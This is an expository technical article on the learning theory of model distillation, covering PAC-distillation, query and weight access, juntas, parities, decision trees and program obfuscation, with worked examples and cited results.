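# The learning theory of distilling one class of models into another

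## Background: simpler copies of trained models, and what it means to learn efficiently

In machine learning, distillation means replacing a trained model with a simpler one that gives almost the same outputs. A small neural network might replace a large one, a single network might replace a committee of networks, or a short series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow might replace a network. The name became common after 2015, but the practice is older. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) lists model compression, mimicking and teacher-student training among the earlier names for much the same idea.

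Distillation was in use well before it had a general mathematical definition. Boix-Adserà's *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) proposed one, called PAC-distillation, modelled on the standard theory of efficient learning.

### Three uses of a simpler copy

One use is to save computing power and memory. Averaging the predictions of many models usually beats any one of them, but then every prediction costs as much as running them all. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed such ensembles into smaller, faster models, with pocket computers and hearing aids among the devices they had in mind, and reported that the loss in performance was usually small. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its present name and a richer training signal. A network that sorts inputs into classes computes a score zᵢ for each class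 and turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The "temperature" T is normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities, so that the small ones on wrong answers become large enough to train on. These small probabilities carry information. For example, a photograph of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but far less likely to be mistaken for a carrot. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's softened outputs. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the smaller network's ordinary training included none of the usual protections against overfitting. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the small network's training images, so it could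 learn about 3s only from the large network's outputs on other digits. After they corrected a single offset, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

People also distil in order to read a model. Decision trees, which reach an answer by testing one feature after another, are much easier to follow than networks. In 1995 Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, treated the extraction of a tree as a learning problem in its own right, with the network as the thing to learn. Ordinary tree-growing programs run short of data near the bottom of the tree, because each test splits the remaining examples into smaller groups. Craven and Shavlik's program, TREPAN, avoids the shortage by generating new inputs that reach the spot in question and asking the network to label them. It considers at least 1,000 inputs before it chooses each test. They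 compared its trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that learns from the original data alone:

| Data set | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's agreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
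| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

So learning trees from a network produced better trees than learning them directly from the data, though the difference was not statistically significant on the promoter data. The trees also had fewer internal nodes. On the protein-coding data, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 and C4.5's averaged 155. Part of this difference arises because TREPAN allows compound tests of the form "at least two of these three conditions hold". If every condition is counted separately, the figures are 36 and 155. By that count, TREPAN's trees were larger than C4.5's on the other three data sets, slightly for heart disease and votes, and by more than a factor of two for promoters (23.8 conditions against 11.2).

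The remaining use does not require the owner's consent. Many companies let customers send inputs to a model and see the outputs, while keeping the model itself secret. Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, described attacks in which someone with only this kind of access, and no prior knowledge of the model's parameters or training data, duplicates what the model does. They found that returning only labels, without confidence scores, did not remove the threat.

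### PAC learning

To say whether any of this is cheap, one needs a standard of what learning costs without a trained model to start from. The usual standard is PAC learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. There is an unknown function f, which assigns each input x a label (0 or 1 from here on), and an unknown probability distribution D over inputs. The learner receives n inputs that come independently from D, together with their labels f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), and must output a function g. The error of g is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input:

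error(g) = P[g(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D

A learning algorithm succeeds on a class of functions if, for every f in the class and every D, it achieves error(g) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The tolerance ε allows for a few mistakes on inputs that are rare under D and may be missing from the sample, while δ bounds the chance that the whole sample is very unrepresentative. This criterion is therefore called "probably approximately correct" learning.

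Such an algorithm has two separate costs, the number of examples and the running time, and they can differ enormously. Suppose the learner knows that f belongs to some finite class G, and simply outputs any member of G that fits all n examples. A member with error above ε fits one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and so fits all n with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn). Adding this up over the class, the chance that any bad member survives is at most |G|·e^(−εn), which falls to δ once

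n ≥ (ln |G| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class, so even huge classes need modest amounts of data. Take k-juntas, functions of d binary variables that depend on only k of them. With d = 100 and k = 10, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose the ten relevant variables, and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions for each choice. Yet at ε = δ = 0.01 the formula gives only about 74,500 examples. Finding a junta that fits them can still take a very long time, because the obvious method goes through the 17 trillion choices one at a time. When the data are noisy, nobody expects a dramatically faster method. Boix-Adserà notes the common conjecture that the time must grow like dᵏ.

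### Variations on the basic model

The definition above does not restrict the form of g. In proper learning, the output must have a specified form, such as a decision tree. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2022), in *Superpolynomial lower bounds for decision tree learning and testing*, remark that for trees this requirement is "not just a feature but the entire point", since people run tree-learning programs to get a tree. The requirement matters even more in distillation, because without it an algorithm could simply return the original network. Some versions of the requirement allow a tree of any size, while others require one no larger than the tree the algorithm is looking for.

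Insisting on a form creates a new difficulty, which is that perhaps nothing of that form matches f. TREPAN's tree for heart disease disagreed with its network on about 6% of test cases, and possibly no tree of that size does much better. Agnostic learning drops the assumption that a perfect match exists and asks only for a g that comes within ε of the best member of the class:

error(g) ≤ min over g′ in G of error(g′) + ε

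The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the class is. The right measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, since ln |G| is infinite for every infinite class. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its members can label those inputs in every possible way, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Consider intervals on a line, where each interval labels the points inside it 1 and all others 0. Intervals can give any two points all four labellings. They can give three points, say at 1, 2 and 3, only seven of the eight, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one, which rules out the labelling 1, 0, 1. The VC dimension of intervals is therefore 2.

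Writing VC for this number, agnostic learning takes a number of examples of order

(VC + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

and no method does better in general, as *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) sets out. When a perfect match does exist, the denominator is ε instead of ε². At ε = 0.01 that is a difference of a factor of a hundred. The reason is that with a perfect match in the class, one wrong answer rules a candidate out for good. Without one, every candidate makes mistakes and the learner has to compare error rates, which is like telling a fair coin from one that lands heads slightly too often: detecting a bias of size ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses.

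There is a smooth passage between the two cases. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a learner whose error exceeds the best achievable error L* by at most a constant times

√(L*·(VC + ln(1/δ))/n) + (VC + ln(1/δ))/n

which matches the known lower bound up to constants at every value of L*. If the best tree is nearly perfect, the first term almost vanishes and learning is nearly as cheap as with an exact match. The formula describes how costs grow, not how many examples to collect, since the constant in the proof is 7·10⁸. Their learner is also improper in general, so it need not return a tree at all.

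A trained network used as a classifier gives the same answer every time, so its labels contain no noise, even if no tree reproduces them. The absence of noise can sometimes improve on the 1/ε² growth in the number of examples needed for distillation. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows how many examples a learner needs when such labeled examples are all it sees. The required sample size depends on the diameter K of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which two of its members disagree. If K is finite, the sample size grows roughly as K^(1/3)/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on VC and δ. If K is infinite, it still grows as 1/ε². Trees over 100 binary variables have a finite diameter of 2¹⁰⁰, because the tree that always answers 0 and the tree that always answers 1 disagree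 everywhere. The cube root of 2¹⁰⁰ is about ten billion, so the absence of noise helps only when ε is below about one ten-billionth, which is too small to matter in practice.

A more promising change is to let the learner choose its inputs. In a membership query, the learner picks any x and receives f(x). To find out whether a variable matters at some input, it can flip that variable, leave the other 99 alone, and see whether the answer changes. Random examples hardly ever include two inputs that differ in only one variable. Membership queries may be impossible when f is a natural phenomenon, because researchers can't obtain a patient with an arbitrary combination of symptoms, but if f is a trained model, each query only requires running the model once.

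### A small decision tree

A decision tree over binary variables tests one variable at each internal node and gives an answer, 0 or 1, at each leaf. Here is one for inputs with d = 100 variables:

```
              x1
          0 /    \ 1
          /        \
        x2          x3
     0 /  \ 1    0 /  \ 1
      0    1      0    1
```

The tree tests x₁ first. If x₁ = 0, the answer is the value of x₂, and if x₁ = 1, the answer is the value of x₃. Its size s, the number of nodes, is 7, and its depth r, the length of the longest path, is 2. The other 97 variables don't affect the answer, so the function is also a 3-junta. Every k-junta can be written as a tree of depth at most k by testing the relevant variables one after another. But a tree of depth r can depend on as many as 2ʳ − 1 variables, since different branches may test different ones.

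Each path from the root spells out a clause, an AND of variables or their negations (¬x₁ means "x₁ is 0"). Paths may stop at an internal node, and the path of length zero counts too. The tree therefore has one clause for each of its seven nodes:

| Clause | Where the path ends |
|---|---|
| the empty clause, true for every input | root, which tests x₁ |
| ¬x₁ | node that tests x₂ |
| x₁ | node that tests x₃ |
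| ¬x₁ AND ¬x₂ | leaf with answer 0 |
| ¬x₁ AND x₂ | leaf with answer 1 |
| x₁ AND ¬x₃ | leaf with answer 0 |
| x₁ AND x₃ | leaf with answer 1 |

For any input, the true clauses are exactly those along the path the input follows. If x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0, these are the empty clause, x₁, and x₁ AND ¬x₃. Joining the clauses for the two paths that end in a 1 with OR gives a formula for the whole function, (¬x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₁ AND x₃). An OR of clauses like this is a DNF, short for disjunctive normal form.

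Now suppose that someone has already trained a network that computes this function somewhere in its millions of weights. A person who wants the tree can ignore the network and learn a tree from labelled examples, or they can start from the network. Starting from the network can never take many more examples or much more running time, because the network can label the examples. Boix-Adserà argues that it often takes far less of both, and recommends an approach he calls "Learn first, distill later": use the computing power to train a flexible model, then extract the simple one with little extra work. How many examples and how much running time does this save, and what must be true of the network for the saving to appear?

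## The formal definition and the three kinds of access

Boix-Adserà's definition involves two sets of models. The source class F contains the models to be distilled, such as all neural networks of a certain size. The target class G contains the permitted outputs, such as all decision trees with at most s nodes. A distillation algorithm A takes a source model f from F and n unlabeled inputs S = (x₁, …, xₙ), drawn independently from an unknown distribution D, and must output some g in G. The error of g, error(g), is again the probability that g and f disagree on a fresh input from D.

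The algorithm (ε, δ)-distills F into G, in n samples and t time, if for every distribution D and every f in F it runs for at most t steps and

P[error(A(S, f)) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

This is PAC-distillation. In the agnostic variant, g only has to come close to the best model in the target class:

P[error(A(S, f)) − min over g′ in G of error(g′) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

The definition differs from PAC learning in what the algorithm knows:

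| | PAC learning | PAC-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | inputs x₁, …, xₙ and their labels f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) | inputs x₁, …, xₙ and the model f itself |
| Unknown | the distribution D and the function f | the distribution D |
| Wanted | a g in G that rarely disagrees with f | a g in G that rarely disagrees with f |

In both columns the error is measured against f. In learning, f is usually the truth, but in distillation it is a trained model with mistakes of its own, and a perfect distillation copies those too. The error of g against the truth is at most the error of f plus the rate at which g disagrees with f. If f is wrong on 5% of inputs and g disagrees with f on 1%, then g is wrong on at most 6%.

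### Never harder than learning, sometimes trivial, sometimes impossible

Since the source model can label the examples, any algorithm that learns F with outputs in G from n labelled examples also distils F into G, with the same guarantee. The only extra computation is n evaluations of f. For this reason, Le and Weber (2026) describe PAC-distillation as a relaxation of PAC learning. Their paper, *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, applies the definition to networks that solve problems on graphs.

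Distillation is trivial if F and G are the same class, because the algorithm can return f unchanged, with no samples and no error, however hard the class is to learn. But the two classes must represent their functions in the same way, not just contain the same functions. For example, a neural network and an explicit description (a list of ten variables and a table of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 answers) can represent the same 10-junta, but converting the network into the description takes work.

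At the other extreme, no algorithm can succeed. In an example from Boix-Adserà, there is only one input, F contains only the function that outputs 0, and G contains only the function that outputs 1. The distilled model is therefore always wrong, however many samples the algorithm uses.

Less artificial pairs fail in the same way. One example is a network that computes the parity of ten variables (1 when an odd number of them are 1), with G the class of decision trees of depth 5. Each path through such a tree tests at most five variables. On uniformly random inputs, the untested variables make the parity 0 or 1 with equal probability, so every tree in G is wrong exactly half the time. This still counts as success under the agnostic variant because no tree in G does better, and an algorithm that always outputs the constant 0 tree meets the requirement. An agnostic guarantee is therefore useful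 only alongside an estimate of the error, which is easy to get by comparing f and g on fresh samples.

### Two sources of difficulty

A learner that knows f may still need to learn about D. The small tree from the previous section answers with x₂ if x₁ = 0 and with x₃ if x₁ = 1. Suppose a network computes this function and the target class allows only trees with a single test. The two sensible candidates are "answer x₂", which fails when x₁ = 1 and x₂ ≠ x₃, and "answer x₃", which fails when x₁ = 0 and x₂ ≠ x₃. Anyone who has the network can work out these conditions, but not how often they occur. If x₁ = 1 on only 10% of inputs, and x₂ and x₃ are independent fair coin tosses, the first candidate has an error of 5% and the second an error of 45%. If x₁ = 1 on 90% of inputs, the errors swap. Choosing between the candidates therefore requires samples from D, though unlabelled samples are enough.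 This difficulty is statistical, and it is the only one in the known-labeling model of Ben-David and Ben-David, which Boix-Adserà names as the closest earlier setting.

The other difficulty is computational. The source is a long list of weights, and the algorithm has to translate it into a model in G. This can be hard even when D is known exactly and G contains a perfect match. For the small tree above, the algorithm has to find which three of the 100 variables matter and the order in which to test them.

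### Choices built into the definition

The algorithm must work for every D, including one that an adversary picked to make it fail. People who distil a model often know something about D, and Boix-Adserà suggests versions in which the algorithm can assume that D has some property. He also proves stronger results for uniformly random inputs than for arbitrary ones.

The second choice, which matters more to anyone who wants to understand a network, is to measure g's error on the same distribution D that supplied the samples. If x₁ is always 0 under D, the one-test tree "answer x₂" has no error, even though the network switches to x₃ when x₁ = 1. More generally, g may omit anything the network does on less than a fraction ε of inputs. At ε = 0.01, a valid distillation can omit a hidden trigger that appears in one in a million inputs. Boix-Adserà lists finding a definition that covers a change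 of distribution as an open problem.

The definition also uses 0–1 error, which measures only whether two answers differ. It doesn't measure how confident the source was, so it doesn't use the softened probabilities that Hinton and colleagues trained on. For models with numerical outputs, Boix-Adserà suggests using a measure such as squared error instead.

### Three kinds of access, compared on a parity

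Under the definition, the algorithm receives f "represented in some manner", which for a network normally means its weights. Many algorithms use less information. With *example access*, the algorithm sees only the source's labels on random inputs, which is ordinary PAC learning. With *query access*, it can also run the source on inputs it chooses. With *representation access*, it can read the weights and internal activations as well.

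For example, a network might compute the parity of ten of its d = 1,000 input variables, on uniformly random inputs. The target class contains the parity of every set of variables, so the task is to find the ten.

Random examples look unpromising at first. Even someone who knows nine of the ten variables has no better than an even chance of guessing the label, so no single variable, and no group that leaves one of the ten out, shows any correlation with it. A program that grows a tree by looking for the most informative variable has nothing to go on. But a learner who knows that the function is a parity can use algebra. Write cᵢ = 1 if variable i is among the ten and cᵢ = 0 otherwise. Each labelled example then gives an equation

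c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ = f(x) (mod 2)

and 1,010 examples determine all the cᵢ with probability above 99.9%. Solving the equations takes on the order of a billion steps, which is nothing for a computer.

This method fails if the network is slightly imperfect. Suppose it gives the wrong parity on 10% of inputs, with no obvious pattern. To a learner who sees only random examples, these mistakes look like random noise. The chance that 1,000 examples contain no mistake is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁶, and a few wrong equations ruin the solution. Trying every set of ten variables would work, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ such sets. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent, but in all known methods it still grows with the number of relevant variables. Noisy parity is so hard to solve that cryptographers use it to build secure systems, including public-key encryption. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020),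 in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, mention this use and trace the problem back to coding theory in the 1950s.

Queries make the imperfect network easy to distill again. The learner picks a random input, flips variable i, and checks whether the network's answer changes. If the network is right on both inputs, the answer changes exactly when variable i is one of the ten. The flipped input is also uniformly random, so the network is right on both inputs with probability at least 80%. By a standard bound, a majority vote over 64 random inputs for each variable classifies all 1,000 variables correctly with probability 99%. This takes 64 × 1,001 = 64,064 evaluations of the network.

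Someone with the weights can do all of this too, because they can run the network. If training has set every first-layer weight on the 990 irrelevant variables to zero, they can also see which variables are relevant without evaluating the network. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the effects of an irrelevant variable can instead cancel out in later layers. Having the weights offers little advantage over queries for parities, but more for decision trees. Boix-Adserà's algorithm for decision trees reads a network's activations and runs faster than any known query method, provided that the network satisfies the linear representation hypothesis.

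### When reading the weights does not help

How much the weights are worth depends on how the network happens to be written. Take the function that answers 1 on a single secret input p, a password of 1,000 bits, and 0 on everything else. One artificial neuron can compute it, with weight +1 wherever p has a 1, weight −1 wherever p has a 0, and a threshold equal to the number of 1s in p. Anyone who reads the signs of the weights has the password, while someone limited to queries would have to guess it. But the same function can also be computed by a program that stores only a scrambled version of p, scrambles each input in the same way and compares the two. Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007), in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, describe this construction and note that, if the scrambling behaves like a random function, the code gives away nothing about p beyond what queries would. (PAC-distillation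 of this function is easy with any kind of access. If p is rare under D, always answering 0 is good enough, and if p is common, it will turn up in the sample.)

A program obfuscator rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but is hard to understand. The most ambitious requirement, the *virtual black box* property, is that whatever anyone can efficiently compute from the rewritten code, they could also efficiently compute just by running it. If obfuscators like this existed for all programs, representation access to an obfuscated network would never be more useful than query access.

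No obfuscator can scramble every program so that its code reveals no more than queries do. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) constructs programs whose original source code anyone can recover from any efficient program that computes the same function, but which nobody can efficiently recover from queries. Roughly, each program holds a secret password and a secret reply, and it returns the reply when it receives the password. When it receives the code of another program, it runs that code on the password, and if the secret reply comes out, it prints both secrets. Someone who has the program's code, however scrambled, can feed it to itself and collect the secrets, but someone who can only send inputs has no such code to send. Under common assumptions, such as the hardness of factoring, the result extends to circuits of threshold gates with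 a fixed number of layers, which are a simple kind of neural network. So the weights of some networks reveal far more than queries do, no matter how anyone rewrites them, at least if the goal is to recover the original exactly.

The notion that remains is *indistinguishability obfuscation*. It requires that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Jain and colleagues showed how to do this for all circuits of polynomial size, assuming that four problems are hard to solve even in subexponential time. One of the four is a version of noisy parity with arithmetic modulo a large prime. Earlier constructions relied on assumptions invented for the purpose, several of which turned out to be false.

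This guarantee is weaker than "reading gives no more than running". Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that, for efficient obfuscators, it is equivalent to requiring that anything one can efficiently learn from the obfuscated program, one could also learn from any other program of similar size that computes the same function. In the password example, this is as good as a virtual black box. If we pad the neuron with idle parts until it is as large as the scrambled version and then obfuscate it, the result reveals no more than the scrambled version does. For other functions, the guarantee may provide little protection, because every program that computes them may be revealing.

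An obfuscated circuit is also a neural network, because each AND, OR and NOT gate can be written as a neuron. Suppose a trained network computes a small decision tree. If the tree is padded to the same size as the network and both are obfuscated, no efficient algorithm can tell the results apart. The obfuscated network therefore loses any useful features that training had left in the activations, and a distillation algorithm that relies on them has no guarantee of working. The tree might still be recoverable from every program that computes the same function, so this does not prove that obfuscation hides it. A distillation algorithm that benefits from the weights of every network in a class must rely on some property of that class. For trained networks, one candidate is the linear representation hypothesis.

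Barak and colleagues also considered a conjecture in the other direction, that if a property depends only on the function a circuit computes and can't be decided efficiently from queries, then it can't be decided efficiently by reading the circuit either. One property that depends only on the function is whether a decision tree with at most s nodes computes it. They left the conjecture open but showed that, if one-way functions exist, it fails when the circuits are known in advance to come from a restricted family. This is usually the situation in distillation, because the algorithm knows that f belongs to F.

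Obfuscating a large network in this way is currently impractical. In *Obfuscation*, Vitalik (2026) estimates that the schemes with the best security proofs take more than λ¹⁰ steps, where λ is a security parameter that is normally 100 or more, so they need at least 10²⁰ steps. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) point out in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* that the known constructions from well-founded assumptions are also insecure against quantum computers, and Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) call whether a quantum-proof version exists the main pressing question in the area. These results limit what an algorithm can guarantee for every network, but they don't establish how readable networks produced by ordinary training are.

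Obfuscation also doesn't protect against an algorithm that only runs the network. The obfuscated network computes the same function, so the algorithm finds the parity's ten variables with the same 64,064 evaluations.

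## Distilling by queries alone: juntas and decision trees

The parity in the last section was easy to extract because each of its ten variables affects the answer at every input. Most juntas don't have this property. For example, flipping one variable in an AND of five changes the answer only if the other four are all 1, which has probability 1/16 on a random input. Flipping all 1,000 variables one at a time also uses 99.5% of the evaluations on variables that never affect the answer.

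### Recovering a junta by binary search

A binary search avoids both problems. Suppose that a network computes a k-junta exactly and gives different answers on two inputs. The learner builds a third input that matches the first on half of the variables where the two differ and matches the second on the rest. The network's answer on this third input must differ from its answer on at least one of the original two. The learner keeps that pair and repeats the step until the two inputs differ in a single variable, which must be relevant. If the original inputs differ in all of 1,000 variables, this takes ten evaluations.

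Here is the search on the small tree from the background section, which answers with x₂ if x₁ = 0 and with x₃ if x₁ = 1, cut down to eight variables:

| Input | Answer | What the learner knows |
|---|---|---|
| 00000000 | 0 | starting point |
| 11111111 | 1 | some variable matters |
| 11110000 | 1 | one of x₁ to x₄ matters |
| 11000000 | 0 | x₃ or x₄ matters |
| 11100000 | 1 | x₃ matters |

To find another variable, the learner needs two inputs that agree on x₃ but get different answers. The inputs 00100000 and 11100000 work, with answers 0 and 1. They differ only in x₁ and x₂, so the learner next evaluates 10100000, which differs from the first input only in x₁. The answer is 1, which identifies x₁. With x₁ and x₃ held at 0, the inputs 00000000 and 01000000 get different answers, which identifies x₂. Eight more evaluations, one for each setting of the three variables, fill in the truth table.

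The learner can find suitable pairs by evaluating the network on N random inputs at the start. For every relevant variable, there is some setting of the other relevant variables at which flipping it changes the answer. If the random inputs include both versions of that setting for each relevant variable, the search can't get stuck: as long as a variable is missing, two of the inputs agree on everything found so far and get different answers. That makes at most 2k patterns, and a random input shows any particular one with probability 1/2ᵏ. All of them turn up with probability at least 1 − δ once

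N ≥ 2ᵏ · ln(2k/δ)

For d = 1,000, k = 5 and δ = 0.01, this comes to 222 random inputs. Five binary searches take at most 50 further evaluations and the truth table at most 32, so the total is at most 304 evaluations. There are about 8 × 10¹² sets of five variables among 1,000.

Bshouty and Costa (2017), in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*, proved that a constant times

k log d + 2ᵏ log(1/δ)

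evaluations are enough when δ is at most 1/k, and the procedure above stays within that bound. Their own algorithm first sorts the variables at random into k³ bins, which reduces the number of evaluations that have to wait for the result of an earlier one. They also showed that every method needs on the order of k log d + 2ᵏ evaluations, by counting. There are about 3.5 × 10²² functions that depend on exactly five of 1,000 variables, and each evaluation gives one bit, so no method can reliably tell them apart with fewer than 75.

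Boix-Adserà restates the upper bound as a theorem that networks computing a k-junta can be distilled with ε = 0 and no samples. The algorithm generates its own inputs, and its output matches the network everywhere, so the distribution D doesn't matter. The network's architecture doesn't matter either.

### The same task from random examples

With only random examples, no known method comes close to this. Trying every set of k variables takes on the order of dᵏ steps. *Learning functions of k relevant variables* (Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio, 2004) lowered this to roughly d^(0.7k) for uniformly random inputs without noise, the first improvement by more than a minor factor. *Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time* (Gregory Valiant, 2012) reached d^(0.6k), and d^(0.8k) when noise flips some of the labels. These were still the fastest known algorithms in May 2025, according to *New Statistical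 and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (Beretta, 2025). The conjecture that noisy data require time of order dᵏ is therefore too strong when taken literally, at least for uniform inputs. A weaker version, in which the exponent must grow in proportion to k, is consistent with these results.

The gap to queries widens quickly with k. At d = 1,000 and δ = 0.01:

| k | Evaluations with queries | d^(0.6k), the scale for random examples | Sets of k variables |
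|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 304 | 10⁹ | 8 × 10¹² |
| 10 | 8,908 | 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10²³ |
| 20 | 9.7 million | 10³⁶ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |

The column for random examples leaves out further factors, so it flatters those algorithms.

Valiant improves on dᵏ by using fast matrix multiplication. He works with noisy parities because Feldman and colleagues had already reduced the junta problem to learning them. In the simpler version of his method, the learner computes the parity of every set of k/2 variables on every example, which gives about d^(k/2) columns of data. If two of these sets together make up the relevant variables, the parity of one predicts the parity of the other combined with the label, apart from the noise. All other pairs look unrelated. Comparing every pair of columns would take dᵏ steps, so Valiant adds the columns together in groups, compares the groups by fast matrix multiplication, and checks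 individual columns only in the few pairs of groups that look related. This gives an exponent of about 0.81k, which a refinement reduces to 0.80k.

A broad family of methods provably needs the full dᵏ. In the *statistical query* model, the learner sees no individual examples. It asks for averages over the data, such as how often x₇ equals the label, and receives answers with a small error. Beretta credits Michael Kearns with the result that learning a noisy parity of k variables takes on the order of dᵏ such queries. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so an average that would identify one parity provides almost no information about the others. The bound doesn't apply to Valiant's algorithm because it uses individual examples.

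These results concern uniform inputs. For arbitrary distributions, the strongest lower bounds on running time assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. An AI system from OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so those bounds no longer have support. The statistical-query bound is unaffected because it assumes no conjecture. Sparse parities provide some further evidence of hardness. The method in the last section recovered a noise-free parity by solving equations, but it relied on random inputs. With arbitrary inputs, the equations may have many solutions, and finding one that uses only k variables is hard. *On the hardness of learning sparse parities* (2015) shows that this is W[1]-hard, even if the output may be any k-junta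 that does better than guessing. Roughly, an algorithm whose exponent of d did not grow with k would give an equally fast way to find k mutually connected points in a graph, and researchers doubt that one exists.

### Learning trees without insisting on a tree

A tree of depth r can depend on up to 2ʳ − 1 variables, so treating it as a junta becomes impractical as r grows. At r = 5, the truth table for 31 variables has about two billion rows, while the tree has at most 63 nodes.

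Ehrenfeucht and Haussler gave the classic algorithm for trees in 1989, and it needs only random examples, from any distribution. In a tree with s nodes, at least one of the two branches below the root contains fewer than half of the nodes. The algorithm tries each of the d variables at the root and solves the smaller branch first. Because the smaller branch has fewer than half the nodes each time, these guesses nest only about log₂ s deep. The running time is therefore d^(O(log s)), where O(log s) means at most a constant times log s. With d = 1,000, s = 63 and a constant of 1, this is about 10¹⁸ steps. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time*, point out that the labels must fit some small tree perfectly, and that the tree the algorithm returns may itself have d^(O(log s)) nodes, which is little use to someone who wants to read it.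 Mehta and Raghavan removed both limitations in 2002 for uniform inputs, without improving the running time.

A much faster algorithm that uses only random examples looks unlikely. Every k-junta is also a tree with about 2ᵏ leaves, so an algorithm that learned trees quickly would also learn juntas quickly. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Open Problem*, also cite a statistical-query lower bound of d^(Ω(log s)), or at least d to the power of some constant times log s. This matches Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's running time apart from the constant in the exponent.

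Queries change this, provided that the output can take another form. Kushilevitz and Mansour used the fact that every function of binary variables is a weighted sum of parities. Write yᵢ = +1 when xᵢ = 0 and yᵢ = −1 when xᵢ = 1, so that a parity becomes a product, and translate the answers in the same way. The small tree is then

f = ½y₂ + ½y₁y₂ + ½y₃ − ½y₁y₃

If y₁ = +1, the last two terms cancel and leave y₂. If y₁ = −1, the first two cancel and leave y₃. In a tree of depth r, every weight is a multiple of 1/2ʳ and the squared weights add up to 1, so at most 4ʳ weights are non-zero. To find them, the algorithm divides all parities into those that contain x₁ and those that don't, uses queries to estimate the total squared weight in each group, and discards any group with none. It then divides the remaining groups by x₂, x₃ and so on. At most 4ʳ groups remain at any stage. Once the estimates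 of the weights are accurate enough, rounding them to the nearest multiple of 1/2ʳ gives the function exactly.

Newer algorithms need far fewer evaluations. Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon (2019), in *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries*, calculated that the deterministic version of Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm needs about 2^(18r) · log d evaluations. At r = 5, the first factor alone is about 10²⁷. Their own deterministic algorithm needs about 2^(5.83r) + 2^(2r) · log d, and their randomised one about 4ʳ + 2ʳ · log d, ignoring lower-order factors. Any algorithm needs at least on the order of 2ʳ · log d. The randomised algorithm sorts the variables into 8 · 4ʳ random bins, learns the function treating each bin as a single variable, and then looks for the relevant variable inside each bin that matters. At r = 5 there are 8,192 bins, so binning helps only when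 d is far larger than 1,000.

These algorithms output a formula. The deterministic one, for example, returns a sum of ANDs modulo 2, which for the small tree is x₂ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃. The formula reproduces the network's behaviour exactly, which may be enough for someone who wants a replacement that needs less compute. But for someone who wants to follow the reasoning, up to 3ʳ ANDs or 4ʳ weighted parities are harder to read than a tree. Turning such a function into a tree of depth r takes time 2^(O(r²)), according to *On Learning and Testing Decision Tree* (2021). A plain search achieves this, because there are fewer than 2ʳ relevant variables to try at each of r levels.

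The same work gives a learner for uniform inputs that returns a tree. It uses on the order of s · log d queries and runs in time (s/ε)^(O(log s)) plus a term roughly proportional to d. Unlike in Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm, the number of variables, d, is not in the base of the power. A model with a million inputs therefore takes about a thousand times as long to distill as one with a thousand inputs, if the hidden tree is the same size.

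### Finding a small tree in almost polynomial time

Practical programs such as C4.5 and TREPAN grow trees greedily from the top, choosing a test that looks informative at each step. Theorists study a version that picks the variable with the largest *influence*, which is the probability that redrawing that variable at random, with the others fixed, changes the answer. Queries make influences easy to estimate. In 2020 Blanc, Lange and Tan proved that when the target is a decision tree of size s and inputs are uniform, this greedy method reaches high accuracy with a tree of s^(O(log s)) nodes. They also constructed target trees of size s for which the method needs almost that many nodes to do noticeably better than guessing.

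The small tree is a mild example of how this can go wrong. All three of its variables have influence ¼, so the greedy method may start with x₂ instead of x₁. It then still has to test x₁ and x₃ on both sides, and ends up with 11 nodes instead of 7.

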